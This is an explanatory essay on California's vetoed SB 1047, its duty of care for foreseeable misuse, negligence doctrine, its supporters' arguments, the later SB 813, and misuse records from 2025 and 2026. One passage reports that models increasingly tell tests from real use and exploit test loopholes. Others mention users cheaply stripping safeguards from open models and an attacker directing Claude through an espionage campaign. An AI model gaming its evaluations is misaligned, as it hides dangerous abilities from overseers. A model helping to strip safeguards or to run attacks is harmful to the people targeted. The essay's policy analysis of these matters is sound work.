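# Why AI safety researchers backed developer responsibility for foreseeable misuse in California's SB 1047

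## What would SB 1047 have required when other people misused a model?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care that their models did not cause, or help someone else cause, a catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote it. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved the final version 30 to 9 the next day, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. No court ever interpreted the bill, so its meaning has to come from its text and from ordinary negligence law, from which its drafters took their main standard.

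### Which models and which harms

The final wording, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to very few companies. It defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Wiener estimated in the spring of 2024 that the largest models at the time had used about a tenth of that computing power, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

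A company would also have created a covered model, and become its responsible developer, if it fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. Anyone who spent less on fine-tuning would have had no duties under the bill.

The bill also gave the original developer duties concerning "covered model derivatives", but its definition includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a published model that a criminal retrains for less. That was probably a drafting mistake, because the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the amended bill, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version, and other clauses required developers to test for what modification could do.

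The duties would have applied only to "critical harms", not to lesser misuse such as writing scam emails with a chatbot. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The same thresholds applied when a model acting with little human oversight did something that, if done by a human, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The definition also covered other harms of comparable gravity.

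SB 1047 covered misuse by counting harms that a model "materially enabled" as well as harms it caused. The bill did not define "materially enabled", though its exclusions give some idea of the limits. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model added nothing material to that software's ability to do harm.

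In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, explained how its backers read these limits. If a model put together a bioweapon recipe from obscure virology papers, the harm would count, since an ordinary person could not have done the same from public sources. But the developer would not have materially enabled the harm if a malicious actor could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

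### The developer's duties

The developer's duties under Section 22603 would have begun before training. It would have had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, build the capability to shut it down, and write and follow a safety and security protocol, publishing a redacted version. The protocol would have needed a testing procedure that accounted for what other people might later do to the model, such as fine-tuning it or removing its safeguards. The developer could largely decide how to meet these requirements.

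The duties most directly related to misuse applied before release. The developer would have had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything other than training, evaluation and legal compliance.

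A developer makes a model "open-weight" by publishing its trained parameters, so that anyone can run and change it. The shutdown duty did not cover copies held by other people, but the duty of care applied to the decision to publish. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) conceded that the bill made open release harder to the extent that a jury would find the release careless.

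After release, the developer would have had to re-examine its safeguards every year, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to California's Attorney General within 72 hours. Those incidents included unauthorized use of the model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

### Enforcement and the August amendments

Under section 22606 the Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. Victims got no new right to sue, though they kept whatever claims existing law gave them. In judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would look at four things, none of them conclusive:

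- the quality of the safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

Compared with other developers, a company that took fewer precautions would look careless, but if the whole industry was lax, it could defend itself by pointing to the others.

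The Attorney General could ask for damages, punitive damages, an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and civil penalties. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the limit rose to 30% for later violations. The bill also voided any contract, including terms of service, that shifted this liability to users in exchange for access.

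Wiener amended the bill heavily in August 2024, and two of the changes bear on misuse. One changed the standard of care. The June text, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, while adding that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The August text required "reasonable care" instead. Calvin said the reason was that models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm. The new phrase focuses on the developer's conduct, whereas the old one came closer to requiring a result. Brookings thought the change would probably make safety less rigorous and the law more certain, which seems right.

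The other change, which Brookings says the AI company Anthropic requested, narrowed enforcement before any harm had happened. Penalties now required a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The enrolled text put no such condition on injunctions, so it does not support Brookings's claim that the Attorney General could not sue at all until critical harm was imminent or had occurred. The spring draft had required harm or imminent risk for injunctions and damages, but not for penalties. Even under the enrolled text, an early injunction would have been hard to get because, as Calvin noted, California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

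### Where foreseeability came in

The only form of "foreseeable" in the enrolled bill is the adverb in "foreseeably public use", a phrase about release, not misuse. An earlier version, from the spring, let a developer certify that its model lacked hazardous capabilities, but the certification was unreasonable if it ignored "reasonably foreseeable" risks. A risk counted as reasonably foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or one of certain government and standards bodies, had already identified it. The test was narrow, roughly limited to known dangers. The Assembly committee removed it in June along with the exemption it belonged to.

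The remaining standard was reasonable care, which depends on what the developer should have foreseen. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". To prove this kind of negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the harm. Reasonable care means taking precautions against dangers that a reasonable person would anticipate, even without knowing who will do the damage or when.

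Negligence is harder to prove when someone else's crime caused the harm, and the first difficulty is showing that the defendant had a duty to prevent it. The Ninth Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court applying California law, started from the rule that people generally have no duty to protect others from harm by third parties. Businesses must protect their customers from foreseeable crime, but most victims of a blackout or an epidemic would not be an AI developer's customers. The court also found that the defendant, which had provided security at a club, had not increased the risk to the plaintiff. A plaintiff suing an AI developer under ordinary law would therefore want to argue that releasing the model increased the risk. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would not have had to make that argument to establish a duty, because section 22603 imposed one directly.

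Causation is the other difficulty. A defendant can argue that the crime was a "superseding cause", a later act that ends the defendant's responsibility. California's rule follows the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, and appears in one of the state's model jury instructions, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025). The defendant has to prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that another person would be likely to exploit the situation it had created to commit this type of act. A vague awareness that criminals exist does not defeat the defence. One California decision quoted in the instruction requires "a particular and foreseeable hazard".

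Under Section 449 of the Restatement, a third person's act, even a criminal one, does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless.

Justice Roger Traynor applied this rule in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955). A building firm left two 26-ton bulldozers on a mesa near San Diego for the weekend, one of them without an effective lock. Three young men who had been drinking started that bulldozer, could not stop it, and abandoned it as it headed toward a canyon. It crossed a freeway and went through a house, seriously injuring the people inside. The jury found for the firm, but the trial judge ordered a new trial, and the California Supreme Court upheld the order. The court held that the firm had a duty to guard against meddlers and that the young men's deliberate misconduct was "one of the hazards" of leaving the machine unlocked.

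The court had recently reached the opposite result in a case about a car, holding that an owner who left the key in the ignition ordinarily owed no duty to people whom a thief might hit. Traynor distinguished the two cases on the grounds that a car thief can usually drive, whereas a meddler may be unable to stop a bulldozer, and a runaway bulldozer can do enormous damage. The firm also knew that the machines attracted curious people, and a simple lock would have prevented the accident. Whether an AI model is more like the car or the bulldozer depends on much the same facts: how likely misuse is, how bad it could get, and whether an effective lock exists.

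Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm however careful it was. SB 1047 was mostly a negligence law, under which liability depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. The ban on release was less clear, because it depended on whether an "unreasonable risk" existed and did not mention care. A developer that tested diligently and still missed a danger might have violated the ban. But a court could also have judged the risk by what a reasonable developer would have known at the time, and the bill's text does not settle which reading is correct.

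### A worked example: an attack on the power grid

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on the computing power to train a model. After the model is released, a user attacks a regional power grid with its help. The model writes the malicious code and guides the user step by step through the utility's control systems, and the attack causes $700 million in damage.

The Attorney General would first try to show that the bill applied. The model cost more than $100 million to train, and records of the training run would have to show more than 10^26 operations. A power grid is critical infrastructure, the blackout caused more than $500 million in damage, and the model gave precise instructions. The developer's best reply would be that an ordinary person could have found the same instructions elsewhere. A smaller blackout could still have led to a penalty, because the penalty clause required only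 that the violation cause some death, injury or property loss. The $500 million figure described the danger that the developer had to guard against.

The attack alone would not prove that the developer was careless. If the developer's own tests had shown that the model could plan intrusions into industrial control systems, releasing it with nothing in place to detect or refuse such requests would be strong evidence of carelessness. So would skipping tests that its protocol promised. Either would be stronger evidence if rival companies were doing better. But if the developer had tested thoroughly and installed safeguards as good as anyone's, and the attacker got past them with a previously unknown method, the Attorney General would probably fail to show a lack of reasonable care.

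Causation could be the hardest part to prove. Penalties applied to a violation that caused harm, so the Attorney General would have to connect the blackout to the developer's failure, not just show that the model helped. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and it is not one if the same harm would have happened anyway. The developer's failure would therefore not qualify if the attacker would have succeeded with another company's model or despite reasonable safeguards. But the attacker's own guilt would not excuse the developer, because under the council's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant stays responsible even when another person was also a substantial factor.

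The developer would presumably still argue that the attack was a superseding cause. The bill does not mention that defence, but a court might well have borrowed it from negligence law. Section 449 would then answer it, because the chance of an attack like this one is what made it careless to omit the safeguard. The developer's own risk assessment could also be used against it, since the bill required it to assess in advance which critical harms its model might enable.

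If the Attorney General won, the penalty could be at most $15 million (10% of $150 million) for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. Both sums are small compared with $700 million of damage. The developer's larger financial risk was monetary damages, which the bill did not cap.

If an employee had revealed the skipped tests before any attack, and the violation did not yet pose an imminent threat to public safety, the developer would have faced no penalty. The Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge to grant an injunction.

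## Who supported the bill, and what did they say about misuse?

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that helps write it and campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Encode Justice was a youth organisation that campaigned on AI. The third was Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. The blog Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, reported that this group contributed the bill's plan for a public computing cluster.

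On the day of the veto, the three groups put out a joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), that listed more than 70 academics, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, several unions and over 180 artists as supporters of the bill. Their reasons differed. According to Astral Codex Ten's reading of its letter to the governor, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA was mostly worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs. AI researchers, Encode Justice and company staff made the fullest arguments about misuse, and some of the researchers had been making them since before the bill existed.

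### What researchers wanted before the bill

Dan Hendrycks, the founder and director of the Center for AI Safety, recommended legal liability for developers in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. In their fictional example, a startup's bioengineering model leaks onto the internet. An extremist group that has tried for years to design a deadly virus, but lacks the expertise, succeeds with the model's help, and millions die.

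Their recommendations include screening customers before giving them access to dangerous capabilities, and requiring developers to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before they publish it. The argument for liability is that people can prompt or fine-tune a general-purpose model to do many harmful things, and the developer or provider is often in a better position than anyone else to add safeguards. Liability would give it a reason to do so.

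Hendrycks and his co-authors offer strict liability as one example. Companies would then try to reduce risk and buy insurance, and their prices would better reflect the damage they do. The researchers do not insist on strict liability, but write that under any regime companies should be liable for harms "they could have averted through more careful development, testing, or standards". This standard is close to negligence, but it might also cover harms that a company could have averted but nobody could reasonably have anticipated.

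*Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper with 25 authors, in May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature. The paper asked regulators to hold developers of the most advanced models legally accountable for harms that can be "reasonably foreseen and prevented". It included harms that "foreseeably arise from deploying powerful AI systems whose behavior they cannot predict". A developer that knew before release that its model was unpredictable could foresee that something might go wrong, so it could not use that unpredictability as an excuse.

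That passage does not mention criminals. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors say that some people will "inevitably" misuse AI, and they call for standards to prevent it. Together, the two passages imply that developers are responsible for foreseeable misuse, but the authors do not say so.

They also wanted much more than SB 1047 would deliver. Developers would have to prove that their plans kept risk within acceptable limits, and would be liable if their safety claims later turned out to be false. Governments would have to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the four professors who would write to California's leaders in August, were among the authors, but Hendrycks was not.

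### Hendrycks and the conflict-of-interest charge

Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, credits Hendrycks with "a big role in drafting" the bill. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) named him in June as one of the bill's chief backers and noted that he was also the safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI.

In *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Pirate Wires, 19 July), Gorrell (2024) reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI safety company launched that week. Gorrell wrote that its tools seemed "positioned to provide the type of auditing data the bill would require". If so, Hendrycks stood to profit from a bill he had helped draft.

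Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it took no position on SB 1047 and would not become a compliance auditor or design products to meet the bill's audit requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake, to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Hendrycks confirmed on X that he would divest. Astral Codex Ten puts the equity at about $20 million, a figure that comes from Hendrycks's own side.

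Critics could fairly ask whether Hendrycks had a conflict of interest, since the bill required outside audits and a new testing company like Gray Swan might well have gained from them. He removed most of the conflict by giving up his shares. His stake also does little to explain his views on liability, which he had published a year before Gray Swan launched. He kept his post at xAI, which the bill might have regulated, for a salary of a dollar a year.

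### The professors' letter of 7 August 2024

The best-known endorsement came from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Bengio and Hinton have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard. They wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both legislative chambers eight days before the amendments of 15 August, so the version they endorsed still required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk.

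The professors discussed misuse briefly, saying that people could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, develop dangerous weapons or cause "other forms of catastrophic harm", and that the danger would grow as companies built agents that act without human direction. They admitted that the nature and timing of these risks were uncertain, but were confident that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to make testing and precautions necessary. They thought that some might appear within years.

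Much of the letter is about whether companies would take those precautions voluntarily. The large developers had already committed to do many of the things in the bill, which the professors cited as evidence that the requirements were practical. But the professors did not trust the companies to keep their word, because the companies had "such massive incentives to do otherwise". Bengio made the same point to TIME, saying that companies "locked in their race for market share and profit maximization" would not solve the problem on their own.

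The professors called the bill "remarkably light-touch." They noted that it had no licensing system, let companies assess their own risks, and "doesn't even hold companies strictly liable" if a catastrophe happens. The word "even" suggests that they thought lawmakers could reasonably have gone further, but it doesn't show that they wanted strict liability, and they did not ask for it.

Their sharpest argument answered investors who had dismissed the bill as a response to science fiction. If the risks were fictional, they wrote, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable for mitigating them". This is a good argument about liability, because a company that pays only after a catastrophe, and is sure there will never be one, should expect to pay nothing.

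The argument works less well for the rest of the bill. Testing, record-keeping and annual audits cost money whether or not the danger is real. In the version the professors defended, the state could also seek penalties for a violation that had harmed nobody. Limits on penalties added in August made the argument fit the bill better than it had when the professors made it.

The letter does not set out a legal theory of foreseeability or use the word. The professors do not explain why a developer should answer for a crime that someone else chose to commit, or discuss duty, causation or superseding cause. One could argue from the letter that public warnings by such prominent scientists put developers on notice, so that nobody could later call the misuse unforeseeable, but the professors did not make that argument.

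They seem to have kept supporting the bill after the change to "reasonable care". In early September, Lessig joined other academics in calling it a "solid step forward", and Hinton signed the employees' statement described below. On the day of the veto, the sponsors were still offering Bengio, Lessig and Russell to journalists as expert supporters.

### Encode Justice

Sunny Gandhi, Encode Justice's vice president of political affairs, did much of the group's public advocacy for the bill. He testified about it on 23 April and 2 July 2024, according to his page, *Sunny Gandhi*, in CalMatters' database of legislative hearings.

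In an August opinion piece for CalMatters, *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point*, Gandhi described the bill as a measure against AI systems that could create bioweapons or crash critical infrastructure. He pointed out that Google and Meta had made international promises about AI safety and were now lobbying against a bill that would turn such promises into law.

Speaking for a youth group, he also argued that social media companies had grown without regulation, and that the harms included mental health crises and the loss of privacy. His generation would inherit the consequences of AI too, so it wanted rules "before the harms have occurred", as he put it elsewhere. This is a reason to regulate early, but it does not by itself show that the law should regulate the developer rather than the person who misuses a model.

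Gandhi addressed the legal question more directly when he answered Nancy Pelosi and eight other House Democrats who had criticised the bill. They argued that the science of testing was not ready. Industry had raised a similar objection since at least June, when Dylan Hoffman of the trade group TechNet told Semafor that it was tricky to foresee AI's harms and predict how people might misuse it.

Gandhi accepted part of this in *Setting the Record Straight*. Like Calvin, he explained the amended standard by pointing to the limits of foresight, and said the bill "simply requires" reasonable care in testing and in taking precautions before release. He also rejected the idea that society should wait for perfect information before reducing a risk, and noted that many leading companies had already committed to the White House that they would do this kind of testing.

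His answer limits what Encode Justice was asking for to responsibility for the dangers that careful testing would have found.

### Two letters from AI company staff

Two former OpenAI employees used the language of foreseeability more directly than the professors had. William Saunders, who had been on the technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy, wrote to the same three leaders on 22 August 2024, soon after OpenAI publicly opposed the bill. Wiener had already amended the bill, and they supported the new version, though they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested.

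Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) argued in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that developing the most advanced models "poses foreseeable risks of catastrophic harm to the public" when it is done "without adequate safety precautions". They cited the *Science* paper as evidence that others shared the concern. They added that existing federal efforts did nothing to stop a company from releasing a product that would "foreseeably cause" such harm. Their examples were unprecedented cyberattacks and help with creating biological weapons, and at least the second implies another person who wants the weapon. Their reasoning has the basic structure of a negligence argument, in which the danger is predictable and comes from leaving out precautions. They did not develop it into a legal test, or separate misuse from harm that a model causes by itself.

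They could add their experience of one company, OpenAI. They wrote that they had resigned because they lost trust that it would develop its systems safely. They said that GPT-4 had gone into use in India before the company's own safety procedures allowed, and that OpenAI had suffered a major security breach despite claiming strict controls. Neither incident caused a catastrophe, which they attributed to nobody having yet built a truly dangerous system. The incidents show that a company may not follow its own rules, which matters because the bill relied on companies to write and follow a protocol. But the incidents are not evidence that anyone was about to misuse a model on a catastrophic scale.

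On 9 September, with the final bill on Newsom's desk, current and former employees of several AI companies published a short second letter that was broader and more cautious than the first. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, they wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They added that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and put "reasonable safeguards" in place.

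Counts of the signers differ. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives 113, Axios says around 120, and the sponsors later claimed more than 120. People may have kept signing after the statement appeared. The signers included Saunders, Kokotajlo, former Google employee Hinton, former OpenAI safety leader Jan Leike, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, and xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele.

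Some signers worked at companies that opposed the bill. Tech.co, citing the *San Francisco Standard*, counted 37 of them: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. They publicly contradicted their employers, or risked doing so if they signed anonymously. The Anthropic signers took less of a risk, because their company had concluded that the amended bill probably did more good than harm.

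Still, the 37 signers were a small, self-selected part of three large companies, so their statement cannot show what most of their colleagues thought. It is valuable for its second claim, that the testing was already possible, because opponents said it was not and the signers came from companies that would have to do it. Feasibility also matters in negligence law, since reasonable care does not include the impossible. But the signers did not say who should pay if a company skipped the tests and someone then used its model to kill people.

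### The same professors and SB 813

Eight months after their August letter, Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell supported a California bill that took a very different approach to liability. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have created voluntary safety certification for AI models, run by private bodies that the Attorney General designated. In a letter dated 17 April 2025 and published by the bill's sponsor, Fathom (2025), they and 17 others praised SB 813 as a way to get companies to deal with "known, foreseeable risks". Developers who took part would receive "certain legal protections".

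The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that, under the version of SB 813 then before the legislature, certification at the time of the injury was an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. Such a defence defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything else. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The committee's staff called this "near total immunity". They said SB 1047 would have set a floor for AI governance, while SB 813 set a ceiling.

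If the developer in the earlier power grid example had a certificate, a hospital patient injured in the blackout would have lost a lawsuit against it under the April version of SB 813, unless the company's misconduct was intentional. Showing that the company had ignored its own test results and left out an obvious safeguard would not have been enough. SB 1047 would not have taken away the patient's claim.

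This is hard to reconcile with the *Science* paper, in which Bengio and colleagues had wanted developers to be accountable for exactly the harms they could foresee and prevent. In the professors' defence, a developer seeking certification would have had to satisfy outside experts that it exercised "heightened care", and the certifiers' plans had to cover cyberattacks and biological weapons. SB 1047 had also already failed, and the signers acknowledged that they might disagree about what further policies were needed. My best guess from the two letters is that they cared more about having someone check a developer's precautions in advance than about who pays afterwards.

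By the committee's hearing on 29 April, McNerney had agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption, described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Courts would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care until the plaintiff produced evidence that it had not. The bill still stalled that year. In October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring it back with a different type of legal protection.

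Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 without either form of protection. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a voluntary system of state-recognised auditors. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under SB 1047, courts would have treated a developer's safety protocol in much the same way.

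## Why did supporters think misuse was foreseeable?

None of the bill's best-known supporters published a complete argument that developers could foresee misuse. Nathan Calvin came closest, in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, recorded for its podcast on 19 August 2024. Yoshua Bengio had supplied another part in the magazine *Fortune* four days earlier. Combined with ordinary negligence law, their points make an argument in four steps:

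1. Developers already know some kinds of misuse to expect, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure.
2. Testing before release can show whether a particular model makes such misuse easier.
3. Testing and safeguards cost little compared with training the model.
4. A developer who releases a dangerous model without reasonable safeguards is therefore careless, even if a criminal does the final act.

Supporters stated the first three steps. Calvin also stated the conclusion, at least for one hypothetical case, but the inference from those steps to the conclusion is a reconstruction. It requires Section 449 of the Restatement, the rule on crimes that a defendant should have guarded against, which neither Calvin nor Bengio mentioned.

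### Two examples of misuse

In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) called SB 1047 "a bare minimum" for regulating the most advanced models against "foreseeable risks", but did not define the phrase. He was responding to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. Senator Wiener's office helped arrange his article, according to a note at the end.

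Bengio's one example of misuse was an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to make child sexual abuse material. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but people did it anyway, and the developer could not take the model back. Bengio wrote that complying with SB 1047 would require developers of much more advanced open models to do more than prohibit "illegal activity" in their terms of service.

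This is good evidence that a developer who publishes a model should expect some people to ignore the rules that come with it. It is weaker evidence about the catastrophes that SB 1047 covered. Child sexual abuse material does terrible damage, but it was not one of them, and Bengio was using a present crime to warn about future models.

Calvin gave a hypothetical example closer to the bill, in which Meta tests "Llama 7", a future open-weight model, and finds that it could very easily exploit unknown software flaws in critical infrastructure. Meta trains the model to reject such requests and then publishes it. Someone removes this safeguard for a very small amount of money and causes a catastrophe. Calvin did not think Meta could disclaim all responsibility, because the user had modified the model "in what we believe is a very foreseeable way". Brookings likewise pointed out that determined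 people could cheaply remove the safeguards from leading open models.

In Calvin's example, misuse is easy to foresee because Meta knows from its own tests what the model can do and knows that the safeguard will not last. Calvin added that developers of closed models have a similar problem, since users get around their safeguards too.

It is harder to argue that misuse was foreseeable if the tests find nothing. Calvin said people would work out over time how much testing and which safeguards were enough.

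Much therefore depends on how well the tests work. AI company staff said in September 2024 that testing was feasible, but feasible tests can still miss things. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the scientific evidence up to December 2025, found that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

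A developer could use this finding to argue that nobody could have foreseen a danger that good tests missed. But if the *Science* paper's reasoning about unpredictable models also applies to unreliable tests, passing them would not be enough to justify releasing a model without safeguards.

### What would reasonable care cost?

Calvin told 80,000 Hours that complying with the bill would probably add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training a model. He based this estimate on conversations with people who knew what the measures involved.

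His figure allows a rough comparison of costs and benefits. The numbers here are an illustration, and nobody has measured the risk they assume. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, the lowest figure in the bill, and care costs 5% of that, or $5 million. Suppose also that the harm to be avoided is $500 million. Care pays for itself if

reduction in the chance of harm × $500 million > $5 million,

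which means that it has to cut the chance of the harm by more than one percentage point. The answer changes a lot with the size of the model and the size of the harm:

| Cost of training | Cost of care at 5% | Harm avoided | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million | $500 million | 1 percentage point |
| $100 million | $5 million | $5 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
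| $1 billion | $50 million | $500 million | 10 percentage points |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $5 billion | 1 percentage point |

The third row looks bad for the bill, but it relies on the assumption that a model ten times as expensive costs ten times as much to test, which may not be true.

Calvin compared safety spending to home insurance, which people buy without being certain their house will burn down. He thought a few percent risk of a really bad outcome justified some spending. In the first row of the table, safeguards would have to remove a third of a 3% risk to break even, and even perfect safeguards would not break even if the risk were only half a percent. Calvin did not claim to know the risk for any particular model.

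The sum also leaves out things that could change the result. It gives no value to lives, although mass casualties were among the harms the bill was meant to prevent. It also ignores who bears each amount. The developer pays the $5 million for care, while strangers suffer most of the $500 million in damage. A company that looked only at its own accounts might therefore skip precautions that were well worth their cost, which is a reason to have a liability law.

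Other omissions make precautions look less burdensome than they are. Calvin's figure covers safety testing and compliance, but a developer may also have to delay a release, turn away legitimate customers or keep the model's parameters private, and the public then loses whatever good the model would have done. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that the bill had downsides even if the risks turned out not to be real. Calvin replied that the costs were small compared with those of training, which is true of testing but leaves out the benefits lost when a model is never released. Precautions may also prevent less misuse than they appear to, because an attacker turned away by one company can try another company's model.

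Estimating expected damage also requires a list of possible harms to assign probabilities to. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main limitation of current risk analysis is that analysts have not anticipated many of the catastrophic risks. The estimate leaves out harms that nobody has thought of, so it may understate the value of general precautions. Such harms are also hard to call foreseeable, so the supporters' argument doesn't cover them.

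### From small crimes to catastrophes

The argument is weakest where it moves from documented misuse to the catastrophes the bill addressed. Anyone with a suitable model and bad intentions can make an illegal image. A biological weapon also requires materials, laboratory work and time, and far fewer people want one. Thousands of cases of illegal image-making are therefore little evidence of how likely someone is to make a biological weapon.

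Calvin conceded much of this. In the same interview, he said that some people had worried about GPT-4 when GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-4 had not given bad actors "a big step up" in their ability to do really dangerous things. He also thought there was "pretty good evidence" that models trained with the computing power of the time were not incredibly dangerous.

His argument for acting anyway was that the next models would be about 100 times bigger and that even their makers did not know what they would be able to do. That is a good reason to test them, but not knowing what a model can do is different from foreseeing that someone will use it to kill thousands of people. Supporters sometimes wrote as if the uncertainty itself made such misuse foreseeable.

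California's rule on superseding cause also requires the particular hazard to be foreseeable, which takes more than knowing that a type of crime occurs. A developer whose tests show that its model can plan an attack on an electric utility has probably foreseen that kind of hazard, even if it cannot name the attacker or the date. Testing could therefore provide much of the required foresight, so the argument is strongest for dangers that a developer has found, or should have found, in its own model.

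A court would judge foreseeability by what the developer knew, or should have known, when it acted, so evidence from 2026 cannot prove that catastrophic misuse was foreseeable in 2024. That evidence can still show whether the supporters' expectations were reasonable, and it affects what a developer releasing a model today should expect.

### What the records of 2025 and 2026 show

Ordinary criminal misuse is now common. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The report cautions that systematic data on AI-enabled crime is still scarce.

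They found clear evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, but less evidence that AI drives the attacks. For example, ransomware attacks on industrial organisations had risen 87% in a year, but AI's contribution to the growth in data theft and extortion appeared limited and probably secondary to other causes. They added that some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without AI.

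OpenAI reported similar findings. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024, and concluded that their operators were adding AI to "old playbooks to move faster", without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, added that such operators typically combine AI with older tools and sometimes use several companies' models. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two Chinese influence campaigns and reported that most of the posts OpenAI found from them drew little or no observable engagement.

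Anthropic's records are more worrying. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (about two thirds) had used its Claude models to develop malware, while only 54 had used them to move through a network they had already broken into, a later and riskier stage of an attack. But the share of accounts that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

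Those ratings come from Anthropic's scoring method and measure how concerning a case is, not whether an attack would succeed. Guru and colleagues also picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Still, their dataset included an espionage campaign that broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The attacker set up Claude to carry out many stages of the operation by itself. That is much closer to SB 1047's cyberattack clause than anything Calvin could point to in 2024, although spying on infrastructure is different from doing $500 million of damage to it.

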